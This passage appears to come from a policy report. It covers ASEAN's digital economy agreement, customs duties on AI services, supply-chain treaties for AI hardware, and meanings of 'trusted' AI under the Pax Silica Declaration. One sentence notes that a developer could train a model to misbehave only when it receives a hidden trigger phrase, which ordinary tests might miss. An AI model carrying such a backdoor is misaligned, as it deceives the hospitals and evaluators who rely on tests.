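The benefit of linking payment systems grows with the number of countries that join. Linking *n* countries creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of countries between which people can pay each other directly. Three members make three pairs, out of a possible 55 for the whole of ASEAN. The fourth country to join gains links to three others, and the eleventh gains links to ten. A country that stays out mostly harms its own shoppers and exporters. A small group can therefore start and expect others to follow without any legal pressure.

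AI safety measures often work the other way. Suppose the same three governments require companies that offer voice-cloning software to check that the speaker has consented. However well they enforce the rule, a fraudster can buy the software from a company in a fourth country and telephone victims in the first three. The fourth country may benefit from staying out, because companies that dislike the rule can move there. Its citizens also get some protection from the neighbours' rule, even though their government hasn't adopted it. Economists call this free-riding, and voluntary participation makes it worse. This matters in Southeast Asia, where online fraud is a large cross-border industry and where the DEFA's provisions include cooperation against scams.

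Some AI rules are like payment links in that each new member makes the arrangement more valuable. If three countries accept each other's test reports for diagnostic software, a developer can test once and sell in all three markets. Other rules, such as a requirement that a doctor review every AI diagnosis, protect patients in the country that adopts them whether or not others follow. Flexible participation should work tolerably for both kinds of rule. It will help least with systems that cause harm across borders, where a regional agreement would have added most to what governments can do alone.

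A large enough first group could reduce the problem. If Indonesia, with more than 280 million people, joined the rule on voice cloning, some providers would probably find it cheaper to apply the consent check everywhere than to maintain a separate product for the remaining members. Legitimate companies might then apply the check everywhere, but a provider that caters to fraudsters would not.

The first projects are likely to be about payments and paperwork. Gan named digital payment systems, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents as possible priorities for 2027, but no project on AI governance. Gan's remarks in AsiaOne's *ASEAN digital economy deal to boost payments, trade and business opportunities* (2026) also stress faster trade and help for businesses that want to expand across the region. Starting with these subjects is sensible if the aim is to show quick results,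 but it means the flexible method will first be tried where it fits best. Success there would be weak evidence of how it would work for AI.

### The ASEAN Guide and what the DEFA could add

ASEAN already had a common text on AI, the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, which its digital ministers issued in February 2024 as voluntary advice for organisations that develop or use AI. The Guide's seven principles are transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability.

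In its more practical part, the Guide advises organisations to decide how much human control a system needs based on the likelihood and severity of harm from a mistake. For example, a film recommendation service can run by itself, but a person should make the final decision when a system ranks emergency patients by urgency. The Guide also contains a risk assessment template and advises governments to train workers, support research and set up a regional working group. It focuses on older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify or predict, and ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI in 2025.

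Nobody checks whether organisations follow the Guide, and ignoring it carries no penalty. Its defenders can reasonably say that ten governments could have agreed so quickly only on a voluntary text, and that a shared vocabulary helps companies facing ten sets of national rules. Still, the organisations most willing to fill in a risk template are probably not the ones most likely to cause harm.

The difficulty in going further is the gap between members. The OECD's venture capital figures showed how far Singapore leads in AI investment, and government capacity is uneven too. Boston Consulting Group reproduces several indices for the ten countries that were then members:

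| Measure | ASEAN average | Lowest member | Highest member | World average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government AI readiness (0–100) | 53 | 37 | 84 | 45 |
| Cybersecurity (0–100) | 68 | 19 | 99 | 52 |
| People using digital payments | 48% | 21% | 95% | 64% |

The figures date from around 2020 to 2022, so some members' scores will have changed since. The AI index, compiled by the consultancy Oxford Insights, combines a government's strategy and digital capacity with the strength of the technology sector and the availability of data. A country can therefore score well because it is ready to use AI in public services, even if it has nobody who can test whether a powerful model would help an attacker write malicious software. The table shows that members' readiness varies more in payments and cybersecurity than in AI, yet ASEAN is going ahead with common projects on payments.

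The DEFA's unpublished wording will determine what it adds to the Guide. Because the DEFA is a treaty between states, while the Guide is addressed to companies, even a weak AI article would give governments a formal reason to keep meeting on the subject. If the article follows the consultants' recommendation, each member would also need to have a governance framework based on international principles. A government with no other policy could meet that duty by endorsing the Guide. The DEFA would then give the Guide some official standing in every member state, but companies could still ignore it unless national legislatures passed laws that bind them.

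### Duties on electronic transmissions

The DEFA may have a more concrete effect on the price of AI services. The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software or streamed films, lapsed in March 2026.

The moratorium covered only customs duties, so governments could still charge value-added tax on foreign digital services. If an Indonesian law firm pays US$1,000 a year for a foreign AI service, a 10 per cent customs duty would add US$100 to its bill but nothing if it used an equally priced domestic service, whereas a 10 per cent value-added tax would add US$100 in both cases. Governments that wanted the moratorium to end argue that they lose revenue as films, books and software move online and no longer cross the border as taxable goods. Its supporters reply that value-added tax can replace the revenue without discriminating, and that customs officers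 have no workable way to inspect and value a stream of data.

The lapse of the WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions removes a shared restraint but does not itself impose any duties, so each government's freedom to charge them now depends on its other agreements. Ten ASEAN members belong to RCEP, and its Article 12.11 obliges them to maintain their "current practice" of charging no duties on electronic transmissions between members. But the article also lets them adjust that practice in light of further WTO ministerial decisions, and lawyers could argue over whether a failure to renew the moratorium counts as a decision. A ban on these duties in the DEFA would remove that doubt if it did not refer to the WTO.

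It is not yet confirmed whether the signed DEFA bans customs duties on electronic transmissions. Boston Consulting Group recommended that members "not impose" them, and such a clause is common in digital trade agreements. GovInsider reports that Singh described something looser, saying that "part of the outcomes of DEFA" would be a consolidated ASEAN position in the debate on the moratorium. A common position in Geneva is a diplomatic aim, and a member could depart from it without breaching a treaty.

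The wording would matter because Indonesia, ASEAN's largest economy, has maintained since 2017 that the moratorium covers the act of transmission but not the software or film transmitted. In 2018 it created tariff headings for intangible goods, with a rate of zero. In its July 2025 framework with the United States, it promised to eliminate those headings and support a permanent moratorium. A DEFA clause that banned duties on "electronic transmissions" without mentioning their content could leave the disagreement among members unresolved.

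Even a clear ban would cover only part of the AI that Southeast Asians use, because such clauses normally apply only to transmissions between the parties. The ban would cover a Thai company's use of a Malaysian firm's model, but not its download of a model's weights from an American server. It is harder to say whether the ban would cover an American model that runs in a Malaysian data centre and answers queries from Thailand. Trade agreements have rules of origin to decide whether a good counts as Malaysian, but there is no settled equivalent for the output of an AI model. Governments that wanted to tax foreign AI while exempting regional AI would have to invent one, which is a practical reason to expect that most won't try.

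### The two-trillion-dollar projection

Officials have promoted the DEFA mainly by saying that ASEAN's digital economy will reach about US$1 trillion by 2030 on current trends and could reach US$2 trillion with the agreement. ASEAN's statement in May attributes these figures to unnamed "studies". The same figures appear in Boston Consulting Group's slides, which mark them "Preliminary" and give three scenarios for 2030. The last column below is calculated from the midpoints of the other two.

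| Scenario | Digital economy (US$) | Digital penetration | Implied size of whole economy (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 1.0–1.1 trillion | 14–15% | about 7.2 trillion |
| Baseline DEFA | 1.4–1.6 trillion | 19–22% | about 7.3 trillion |
| "North Star" DEFA | 1.9–2.0 trillion | 26–28% | about 7.2 trillion |

The US$2 trillion estimate therefore assumes the most ambitious version of the agreement, the North Star. The baseline version concentrates on cross-border trade, payments and cybersecurity. The North Star adds further cooperation on data, emerging technology and talent, to which the consultants attribute another US$400–600 billion. JETRO expected commitments on some of these subjects to be among the weakest. If JETRO is right, the study's baseline of US$1.4–1.6 trillion would be the more appropriate figure to quote.

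The last column suggests a second problem. The slides don't define "digital penetration", but if it means the digital share of the economy, as seems likely, then the whole economy is about the same size in every scenario. The extra trillion would be existing activity that becomes digital, such as a shop that starts selling online, and very little of it would be new income. That could still be worthwhile, since digital sales may be cheaper and reach more customers, but doubling the digital economy would mean much less than it might seem to.

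The timing makes the target even harder to reach. The consultants worked in 2023, when ASEAN hoped to finish negotiating by the end of 2025. The agreement will enter into force in May 2027 at the earliest, which leaves it less than four years to produce its effect by the end of 2030. JETRO thought less developed members would need transition periods of five to ten years.

Other forecasts are also much lower. A report by Google, Temasek and Bain, which Cepeda cites, puts the region's digital economy at US$368 billion in 2026 and forecasts that it will pass US$1 trillion only by 2035. Reaching US$2 trillion in four years from US$368 billion would require growth of about 53 per cent a year. The comparison is not exact, because the report measures the gross value of online sales, while the US$2 trillion forecast also includes hardware, telecommunications and the digital activity of other industries.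 Politicians and journalists nonetheless quote the two series side by side.

Repeating these projections doesn't confirm them. China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) reports an Indonesian bank economist's estimate that the DEFA would raise digital penetration from 14–15 per cent to 26–28 per cent, exactly the consultants' range. GovInsider attributes the US$2 trillion figure to an internal calculation by ASEAN's secretariat. By September 2026, Daily Tribune's *DEFA*, a Philippine newspaper's page of stories on the agreement, carried a headline that put the figure at US$3 trillion and attributed the expectation to ASEAN's economic ministers. Civil society groups asked in 2025 for the full study, including its methodology and assumptions, and questioned why Australia was paying for the economic modelling of ASEAN's agreement. Australian funding doesn't make the estimate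 wrong, but without the model, outsiders can't test how much of the projected growth comes from the treaty and how much from the assumptions.

Singh said that poorer members at first thought the DEFA would mainly benefit Singapore and Malaysia. The negotiating team responded by "showing the money", with estimates that the largest relative gains per head would go to less developed members, among which Singh named Indonesia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. A country that starts from a low base can have a larger relative gain and still gain less in absolute terms. If digital activity per person rose from US$100 to US$600 in one country and from US$10,000 to US$40,000 in another, it would grow sixfold in the first and fourfold in the second, but the second would gain US$29,500 more per person. The argument evidently persuaded ministers, but it does not fully answer their original worry.

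### Criticism and the case for flexibility

Much of the public criticism of the DEFA concerns secrecy. In October 2025, digital rights, labour and consumer groups asked ASEAN's governments for the draft text and a role in the talks, according to the Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement* (2025). One of their fears was that the agreement would stop regulators from auditing source code and algorithms for bias. In September 2026, groups again called for the text and for stronger protection of privacy, workers and regulatory autonomy, according to Liang's *Civil society groups question ASEAN’s digital economy pact* (2026). Philippine labour groups repeated the complaint about transparency after the signing.

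These critics worry more about what the treaty might forbid governments to do about AI than about what it fails to require. Analysts who spoke to China Daily came closer to saying that it underplays AI risk. In the newspaper's summary, they judge success by whether members can respond to the risks of technologies such as AI, not by the economic gains. Catherine Setiawan, a researcher for the Global Index on Responsible AI, called for accountability mechanisms for digital platforms and stronger data protection. Others pointed to the electricity and water that data centres consume. Neither the analysts nor the official statement mentioned the dangers that AI safety institutes focus on, such as AI systems helping with cyberattacks or humans losing control over them.

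The negotiators defend their approach by arguing that members start from very different positions. A firm duty to test AI systems would have little effect in a country without the staff to do so, and a poor country might refuse to sign an agreement that exposed it to complaints from richer neighbours. Technology also changes faster than treaties, so the consultants advised negotiators to specify outcomes and principles instead of particular technologies or standards.

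This defence is a persuasive argument against giving all eleven members the same detailed duty at once, but a weaker one for giving none of them a firm duty on AI, if that is what the text does. The members could have followed RCEP's method and accepted a simple obligation, such as informing each other of serious AI incidents, with immediate effect for those that were ready and several more years for the rest. Such a duty would not have required a testing laboratory or fixed a technical standard that might soon be out of date. Allowing for later commitments without setting a deadline places less of a burden on poorer members, but it also requires nothing further of Singapore, Malaysia or Vietnam, whose governments could carry out more demanding commitments now.

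## Supply-chain resilience as a treaty commitment

The official summaries of the DEFA describe no provision that would help a data-centre company whose processors fail to arrive. Southeast Asian governments have addressed supply disruptions in other agreements, several of which grew out of shortages during the COVID-19 pandemic. The near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 gave governments a new reason to want such agreements. *The Strait of Hormuz crisis affects more than just oil* (Geldard, 2026) reports that the conflict has also disrupted supplies of methanol, aluminium, sulphur and graphite. Chip factories clean silicon wafers with sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur, so a blocked strait can affect the supply of AI hardware.

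### Resilience and its neighbours

Supply-chain resilience is a supply chain's ability to keep delivering during a shock and recover afterwards. It depends on how far deliveries fall and how long they take to return to normal.

Efficiency means low cost in normal times, and it often conflicts with resilience because spare machines and extra stock cost money and go unused until something breaks. Self-sufficiency means making the product at home. A country that makes all its chips in one domestic district is self-sufficient, but a single earthquake could leave it with none. Security of supply is a buyer's assurance of getting what it needs at a tolerable price. A government can have that assurance without a resilient supply chain by holding a year's stock or paying to be first in the queue, which may push another country further back.

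Treaties tend not to separate these ideas. The Supply Chain Agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), a US-led grouping of 14 countries, defines a "supply chain disruption" in detail but does not define resilience. The published text, DFAT's *Indo-Pacific Economic Framework for Prosperity Agreement Relating to Supply Chain Resilience*, usually lists resilience among nine qualities, including efficiency, security, fairness and inclusivity. A government could therefore report that it was carrying out the agreement whether it cut spare capacity for the sake of efficiency or paid for more.

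### When a chip-packaging plant stops

The numbers in this example are invented. A data-centre company needs 1,000 packaged processors a month and holds no stock. Each packaging plant has a 5 per cent chance of being out of action in a given month. The company can buy all 1,000 from one plant or 500 from each of two.

If the two plants fail for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing both in the same month is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Suppose instead that both plants depend on the same power grid, which fails in 3 per cent of months and stops them both. Each plant also fails independently in about 2.06 per cent of the remaining months, which keeps its total risk at 5 per cent. The chance of losing both is then 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.0206², or about 3.04 per cent.

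| Suppliers | Full delivery | Half delivery | No delivery | Average gap between months with no delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plant | 95% | – | 5% | 20 months |
| Two independent plants | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 400 months |
| Two plants on one grid | 93.04% | 3.92% | 3.04% | 33 months |

The average delivery is 950 processors a month in every row, so a buyer comparing only averages would see no difference. With two independent plants, the company has a shortage more often than with one, but it almost never loses its entire supply. Two plants on the same grid would look just as diversified on a list of suppliers, but the company would lose its entire supply about twelve times as often as with two independent plants.

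More generally, if each plant fails with probability *p* and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the chance of losing both is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). The correlation is 0 when the failures are unrelated and 1 when the plants always fail together. Here the shared grid gives a correlation of about 0.59. Failures in different countries can be correlated too, for example because the plants buy the same chemical, use the same shipping lane or need export licences from the same government.

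Governments can also make supply failures correlated by how they react to a shortage. Suppose the two independent plants are in different countries and the company is in a third. Whenever one plant stops, there is a 50 per cent chance that the other plant's government reserves the remaining output for domestic buyers. The company's chance of receiving nothing is now 0.25 per cent plus half of 9.5 per cent, or 5 per cent, the same as with a single supplier. A promise not to restrict exports would bring the risk back down to 0.25 per cent, but it would not help if a grid failed.

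### What a government must do on the day

The IPEF agreement, in force since February 2024, has 14 signatories, including seven ASEAN states. It contains most of the mechanisms that treaties use to make supply chains resilient. To see what it requires, suppose that a packaging plant in Singapore stops production and Australia runs short of processors.

Australia can call an emergency meeting of the Crisis Response Network, which consists of one senior official from each member. The network "should meet" within 15 days. Australia must then share what it knows about the cause of the disruption, its likely length, the sectors at risk and the help it wants. The main firm duty in a crisis thus falls on the country that asks for help. The other members are "committed to supporting" its response "to the extent possible", so Singapore, for example, would not have to send Australia any chips. The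 agreement suggests that members might encourage companies to increase production, find alternative shipping routes, buy jointly or process exports faster.

The early-warning commitments are weaker still. Each member had to give the others a list of its critical sectors or key goods within 120 days of joining, but members only "intend to" monitor import dependencies, prices and trade volumes for those goods. A member that expects a disruption can call the network before it happens, but Singapore has no duty to warn anyone that its plant is in trouble. The agreement also does not require a government to reveal confidential business information, which would often include the figures an Australian buyer would most want, the plant's stocks and spare capacity.

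Joint mapping means tracing who supplies whom, from raw materials to finished goods. A stress test then simulates a shock to find which link would break. Members intend only to "explore" mapping, and the network must "consider" stress tests. These could be the most useful tools in the agreement, because a map that covered power supply as well as company names would show that two plants share a grid. The work is of little use unless it is done before a shock, but it requires nothing of governments on the day of the shock.

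A separate body, the Supply Chain Council, handles support for second suppliers. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Council organises experts to map supply chains, identify bottlenecks and look for ways to diversify concentrated sources. If at least three members list a product, the Council can set up a team to write an action plan for it within a year. The plan may recommend new sources, joint financing or research, but members do not have to follow it or join the team. A new packaging plant takes far longer to build than most shortages last, so second suppliers can reduce the chance of losing all supply only if governments and companies invest well before the shock.

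On exports, members "intend to avoid unnecessary actions that would exacerbate shortages". "Intend" is at least as weak as "endeavour", and a member that objects to another's conduct can only request consultations. The security exception also lets each member take any measure it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. This exception matters more for AI than for most goods, because the agreement gives Southeast Asian data centres no protection if the United States tightens export controls on processors.

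The text does not mention chips, although any government can put them on its list. It also has little to do with AI safety. The most relevant provision covers cooperation on cyber incidents that affect critical sectors, which might help if someone used AI to attack a port or a chip factory. Members can give six months' notice of withdrawal starting in February 2027, three years after the agreement took effect.

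### The right to keep scarce goods at home

Article XI of the GATT generally forbids WTO members from restricting exports through bans, quotas or licences, but not from taxing them. Paragraph 2(a) exempts restrictions that a member applies "temporarily" to prevent or relieve "critical shortages" of food or other products essential to the exporting country.

The WTO's Appellate Body interpreted these words in 2012, in a case about China's limits on exports of raw materials, including a grade of bauxite. It held that a measure is temporary if it bridges a passing need, and that a shortage is critical only if it is of decisive importance. China's restriction on bauxite failed this test, having lasted about a decade with no sign of ending.

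By that standard, Singapore would have a reasonable case for keeping its remaining processors at home for a few weeks so that its hospitals and banks could continue to operate, but a poor one for reserving them for years to help local AI companies. The exception depends on the exporter's needs, so under paragraph 2(a) it would not matter if Australia's hospitals needed the processors more.

The five agreements differ in how far they limit this right:

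| Agreement | Status in December 2026 | Shortage exception | Chips or AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPEF Supply Chain Agreement | In force since February 2024 | Unchanged | None named; each government makes its own list |
| ASEAN–Australia–New Zealand upgrade | In force since April 2025, later for some parties | Kept, with a duty to explain and consult | None named |
| ASEAN Trade in Goods upgrade | Signed October 2025; start unclear | Kept in the original; effect of upgrade unclear | None known |
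| China–ASEAN upgrade | In force since 1 December 2026 | No known change | None in the definition of essential goods |
| Singapore–New Zealand essential supplies | In force since 17 July 2026 | Removed for listed goods | Computer processing and storage units |

The upgraded agreement between ASEAN, Australia and New Zealand mostly adds procedure. The *2023 AANZFTA Second Protocol* (Centre for International Law, 2023) incorporates Article XI in full, including the shortage exception. A party that uses the exception must, on request, tell the others why it imposed the restriction and how long it will last, or publish the restriction. It must also give any partner that may be seriously affected a reasonable opportunity to consult.

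A separate article covers "essential goods" in humanitarian crises, epidemics and pandemics. The *AANZFTA upgrade National Interest Analysis*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT), presents it as a lesson from COVID-19. Parties must not impose new restrictions on these goods unless necessary, and any restriction must be targeted, proportionate, transparent and temporary. A party must also "positively consider" another party's request for essential goods. But these duties apply only "to the extent possible" or subject to the supplier's own situation. The article also preserves the parties' WTO rights and excludes dispute settlement.

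The article would rarely apply to AI hardware. The agreement defines essential goods as those a party considers essential "for disaster relief and urgent medical purposes" (ASEAN, 2024). A government might argue that a processor for a hospital scanner qualifies, but it could hardly argue the same for a commercial data centre's order. Nor is an ordinary plant stoppage a humanitarian crisis. The upgrade took effect in April 2025 (Medina, *What the AANZFTA Second Protocol Means for ASEAN Trade*). Business Chamber Queensland, an Australian business group, listed Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam, Australia and New Zealand as the first parties, with October start dates for Thailand and Myanmar.

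ASEAN's 2009 agreement on trade in goods among its own members also incorporates Article XI, so it keeps the shortage exception. In October 2025, ASEAN governments signed an upgrade meant partly to keep essential goods moving in a crisis. It is unclear whether the upgrade has taken effect or goes further than the agreement with Australia and New Zealand.

China and ASEAN signed an upgrade to their free trade area on 28 October 2025, and supply-chain connectivity is one of its nine areas (MLex, *China, ASEAN sign upgraded Free Trade Area 3.0 to deepen regional integration*, 2025). The chapter, which China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) publishes as *Supply Chain Connectivity*, defines a supply chain broadly enough to include the technologies and companies behind a chip. However, it again limits essential goods to those for disaster relief and urgent medical purposes, though this time the definition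 applies during any supply-chain disruption as well as in a humanitarian crisis. JETRO (2025) describes the chapter as creating mechanisms to maintain trade in essential goods during disruptions.

China supplies most of the world's processed rare earths, so a promise about them would be the most valuable one it could make for ASEAN's chip industry. The definition of essential goods gives little reason to expect such a promise. Enforcement is also uncertain. The preamble to ASEAN's *ACFTA 3.0 Upgrade Protocol* (2025) notes that the negotiators did not amend the existing agreement on dispute settlement, which leaves open whether a government could use that agreement to bring a complaint under the new chapter.

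### Singapore and New Zealand give up the exception

The Agreement on Trade in Essential Supplies between Singapore and New Zealand goes much further, though it covers only those two countries. Its paragraph 17 provides that GATT Article XI:2(a) "shall not apply" to exports of listed products between them. If Singapore runs critically short of diesel, it can no longer use the shortage exception to stop shipments to New Zealand. MTI's *Agreement on Trade in Essential Supplies with New Zealand (AOTES)* understates this commitment by describing it as one not to impose "unnecessary" export restrictions. Paragraph 17 contains no such qualification, although paragraph 16, on other actions that worsen shortages, does.

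The promise binds governments, so it does not oblige any company to sell or guarantee a price. It removes only the shortage exception, so a government might still try to justify a ban on other grounds, such as security. But the agreement is an annex to the two countries' free trade agreement, and the annex does not exclude that agreement's dispute settlement.

It also requires more of governments when a shock hits. A government that plans a measure likely to harm trade in listed goods must tell the other in writing, as soon as practicable, what the measure is, the reason for it, when it will start and how long it will last. In an emergency it may act first and explain afterwards. This puts the duty to give information on the government restricting trade, whereas the IPEF agreement puts it on the one asking for help. If the other government requests consultations, the first must reply within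 seven days and meet within 30. Under the ASEAN agreement with Australia and New Zealand, a government can normally take 60 days to respond to a request for technical consultations, by which time a company with a month's stock would have run out.

New Zealand Parliament's *Protocol to Amend the Agreement between New Zealand and Singapore* (2026) identifies the goods by six-digit customs codes. Singapore's list has 70 codes, mostly for food. New Zealand's has 42, for products such as fuel, plastics, steel and medical equipment. Two of the 42 cover computer processing units and storage units. In customs language, a processing unit is a machine such as a server, not the chip inside it. Neither list includes integrated circuits. Paragraph 17 would therefore cover a ban on exporting many servers, but not a ban on exporting bare processors.

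New Zealand's list also includes lithium-ion batteries, which data centres use for backup power, and a type of steel used in electrical transformer cores. These goods have many other uses, and nothing suggests the negotiators chose them with AI in mind. The version in MFAT's *Protocol to Amend the Agreement between New Zealand and Singapore* (2026) gives only broader four-digit headings because the governments wanted to protect sensitive data. Their caution is understandable, since a precise list of a country's essential goods would also help anyone who wanted to put pressure on it. But companies need the precise list to know whether their goods are covered.

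The agreement grew out of a non-binding declaration that the two governments made during the pandemic in 2020, according to MFAT's *Agreement on Trade in Essential Supplies with Singapore*. Several paragraphs follow the IPEF agreement almost word for word, but one important commitment is firmer. IPEF members "intend to avoid" unnecessary actions that worsen shortages, whereas Singapore and New Zealand "shall refrain from" them. This supports the argument that soft wording can prepare the way for binding commitments, though this has not yet happened with AI clauses.

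It was also an unusually easy case. New Zealand wants Singapore's refined fuel, and Singapore wants New Zealand's food. Neither was likely to become hostile to the other. A similar promise on advanced processors would be much harder to obtain, because the countries that make them also want more for themselves.

### Evidence that the mechanisms work

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these agreements has shortened a shortage or prevented an export ban. The public record mostly shows that officials have met. The U.S. Department of Commerce records the first virtual and in-person meetings of the IPEF bodies and an August 2024 US list of critical sectors and key goods. DFAT's *IPEF Supply Chain Agreement* reports that members "are developing" action plans for particular sectors.

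Governments created the IPEF network for events like the Hormuz crisis, but there is no public account of whether anyone called an emergency meeting or what came of it. This may be partly because the IPEF bodies' reports and recommendations are confidential by default, which also means that the network's success or failure could go unnoticed.

Governments have acted as though their existing supply-chain commitments were not enough. Singapore and New Zealand signed their agreement in May 2026, when Singapore was planning for reduced flows through the strait until at least the end of the year, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore and New Zealand sign world-first essential supplies trade agreement* (2026). They brought it into force in less than eleven weeks. In June the members of the CPTPP, the Trans-Pacific trade pact, told their officials to "accelerate" work on stronger supply-chain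 provisions, in a statement published by Global Affairs Canada (2026). These actions suggest that governments want such agreements, but they don't show whether the agreements work.

A researcher could test the Singapore–New Zealand agreement fairly well by comparing shipments of listed products between the two countries, before and after July 2026, with shipments of similar unlisted products and with shipments of the same products to other destinations. However, the governments probably listed the goods they most expected to keep trading, which would weaken the comparison. And if neither government ever wanted to impose a ban, the figures would look the same whether or not the promise had any force.

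### The cost of bringing production home

Some governments would rather make critical goods at home than rely on such promises. The OECD (2025) modelled what would happen if countries did this widely and found that global trade would fall by more than 18 per cent and global real GDP by more than 5 per cent. Resilience would not consistently improve, and GDP would become less stable in more than half of the economies studied. In a speech launching the work, the OECD (2025) estimated that individual OECD countries would lose between 3.2 and 13.1 per cent of GDP.

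A country that buys only at home avoids many foreign shocks, but it becomes more exposed to domestic ones, since its factories may share a power grid, a port and a fault line. It also loses the foreign suppliers that could have helped it through a domestic shock. The OECD would prefer that countries find more suppliers abroad, such as Thailand for some plastics or Latin America and Africa for minerals.

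These results are a strong argument against relocating production across the whole economy, but they are less informative about a single strategic product. A country could subsidise one packaging plant as a second source while still importing most of its chips, at a cost of a tiny fraction of GDP. The invented example shows how to judge such a plan. Suppose that a month with no processors costs the data-centre company US$5 million, and that a month with half its processors costs only US$1 million, because it can postpone its least urgent work. With one plant, the expected loss is US$250,000 a month. A second, independent plant reduces it to about US$107,500, and a second plant on the same grid reduces it to about US$191,000. If splitting its orders costs the company an extra US$100,000 a month, only the independent plant is worth the money.

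In the calculation, a supplier's nationality matters only if it affects the chance of failure. Governments that buy AI hardware increasingly disagree about which foreign suppliers are safe to depend on, and the governments behind the Pax Silica Declaration want to build supply chains among partners they trust.

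## What makes a partner or a system trusted

In AI trade, officials use the word "trusted" in three senses, and a supplier can meet one of them while failing another:

- Approved origin: the supplier comes from a country that the buyer's government accepts. An official can check where the company is based, who owns it and where it made the product.
- Political alignment: the supplier's government takes the buyer's side on security and foreign policy. AI researchers use "alignment" differently, for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend.
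- Tested behaviour: someone has examined the system itself and found that it behaves as required, for instance that a program for reading X-rays misses no more than a set share of tumours.

Origin and political alignment often but not always coincide. The United States might accept a chip from an American-owned factory in Malaysia, whose government is neutral, and reject one from a Chinese-owned factory in the Philippines, a US ally. Both senses of trust mainly concern security of supply, spying and sabotage, so a hospital cannot use either to judge whether an AI system will injure its patients.

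### Three hard cases

Suppose that a Chinese-owned plant in Southeast Asia packages a processor for an AI server. This is realistic, because Chinese capital is invested in much of the region's industry, as an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes. Whether the chip has an approved origin depends on whether the buyer goes by the plant's location or its owner. Singapore, for example, has joined Pax Silica, but the Chinese owner of a plant there is still subject to Chinese law. Electrical tests and X-rays of sample chips would find ordinary defects, but they are worse at finding deliberate tampering, and they can't show whether Beijing might one day order the owner to stop shipping.

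American defence rules give more weight to who owns the plant. According to the Lowy Institute, the Pentagon may not sign new contracts with blacklisted Chinese-linked firms from June 2026, and a ban on buying from them indirectly follows in 2027. A defence contractor might then have to reject a flawless chip if the owner of the plant that made it were on the blacklist.

A Chinese model with public weights would fail on origin and political alignment even if an independent laboratory had tested it thoroughly for medical use. But a hospital can download the weights and run the model on its own machines, so patient data need not leave the building and no foreign government can switch the model off. The remaining worry is that a developer could train a model to misbehave only when it receives a particular phrase, which ordinary tests might never include. Origin is therefore still useful evidence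 where testing is incomplete, although it is a crude substitute for testing.

A US ally would accept the origin of an untested American model for reading X-rays and the government behind it, but nobody knows how often the model misreads an image. If a hospital uses it as a remote service, the supply is not fully secure either, because the provider can change the model and the US government can cut off access.

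| Case, judged by a US ally | Approved origin | Political alignment | Tested behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip packaged by a Chinese-owned plant in Southeast Asia | Depends on whether location or ownership counts | Host government may pass; owner's government fails | Can pass for ordinary defects |
| Well-tested Chinese model with public weights | Fails | Fails | Passes, except for possible hidden behaviour |
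| Untested American model | Passes | Passes | Unknown |

A hospital that cared only about its patients would choose the Chinese model over the American one. A defence ministry might reasonably refuse both.

### What the Pax Silica Declaration commits its signatories to

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The declaration contains some form of the word "trust" five times but never defines it (Australian Department of Industry, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025).

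One of the five uses of "trust" comes close to describing tested behaviour. The signatories recognise that "trustworthy systems are essential" to their security and prosperity, but the text that follows describes no test, standard or testing body. The other four uses concern companies, governments and infrastructure. The signatories support a "trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors", which suggests approved origin. They promise access to "trusted partners" and want an economic order "based on trust", which suggests political alignment. They also seek "trusted information networks", including cables and data centres, and want to protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control", which mostly concerns who owns or runs it.

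The closest the text comes to a criterion for trust is a reference to "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices". That phrase concerns market conduct such as dumping, so a company could meet the standard while selling a dangerous model. Frontier foundation models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, appear once, in a list of products on which the signatories encourage partnership.

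Most of the undertakings use verbs that carry the least legal force, such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". In the most definite one, the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Even this is not a legal duty, because the text is a political declaration, and drafters commonly write "will" instead of "shall" to make that clear. The signatories also "intend" to take complementary action against non-market practices and to cooperate on investment security. They acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, so signing does not in itself oblige a government to adopt US export controls.

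The Pax Silica Declaration contains no admission criteria, reporting duties, joint committee or complaints procedure. The Lowy Institute describes it as two non-binding pages with no enforcement mechanism. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some observers have nonetheless called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The Declaration gives members no such power, but it could help them coordinate powers they already have. The Netherlands, for example, has since joined and is home to the only company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns.

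### From seven signatories to 25

Some accounts give more than seven founders, apparently because they also include governments that attended the first summit. India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February 2026. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, said at the time that India and the United States were affirming a "pro-innovation approach" to AI, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). The Philippines signed in April. The European Union and nine countries signed at a second summit on 25 June, bringing the total to 24. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories by August.

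The text of the *Pax Silica Declaration* has stayed almost the same as membership has grown. The copy on the Lithuanian government's page differs from the Australian one in a single phrase, with "enhancing" investment security in place of "cooperating on" it. New members have therefore had little to negotiate or give up.

The Pax Silica declaration is worded loosely enough for governments to sign it for conflicting reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to "tech sovereignty", alongside a package of measures to strengthen Europe's own chip industry. In an essay quoted by Simanjuntak (2026), Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnerships with the United States.

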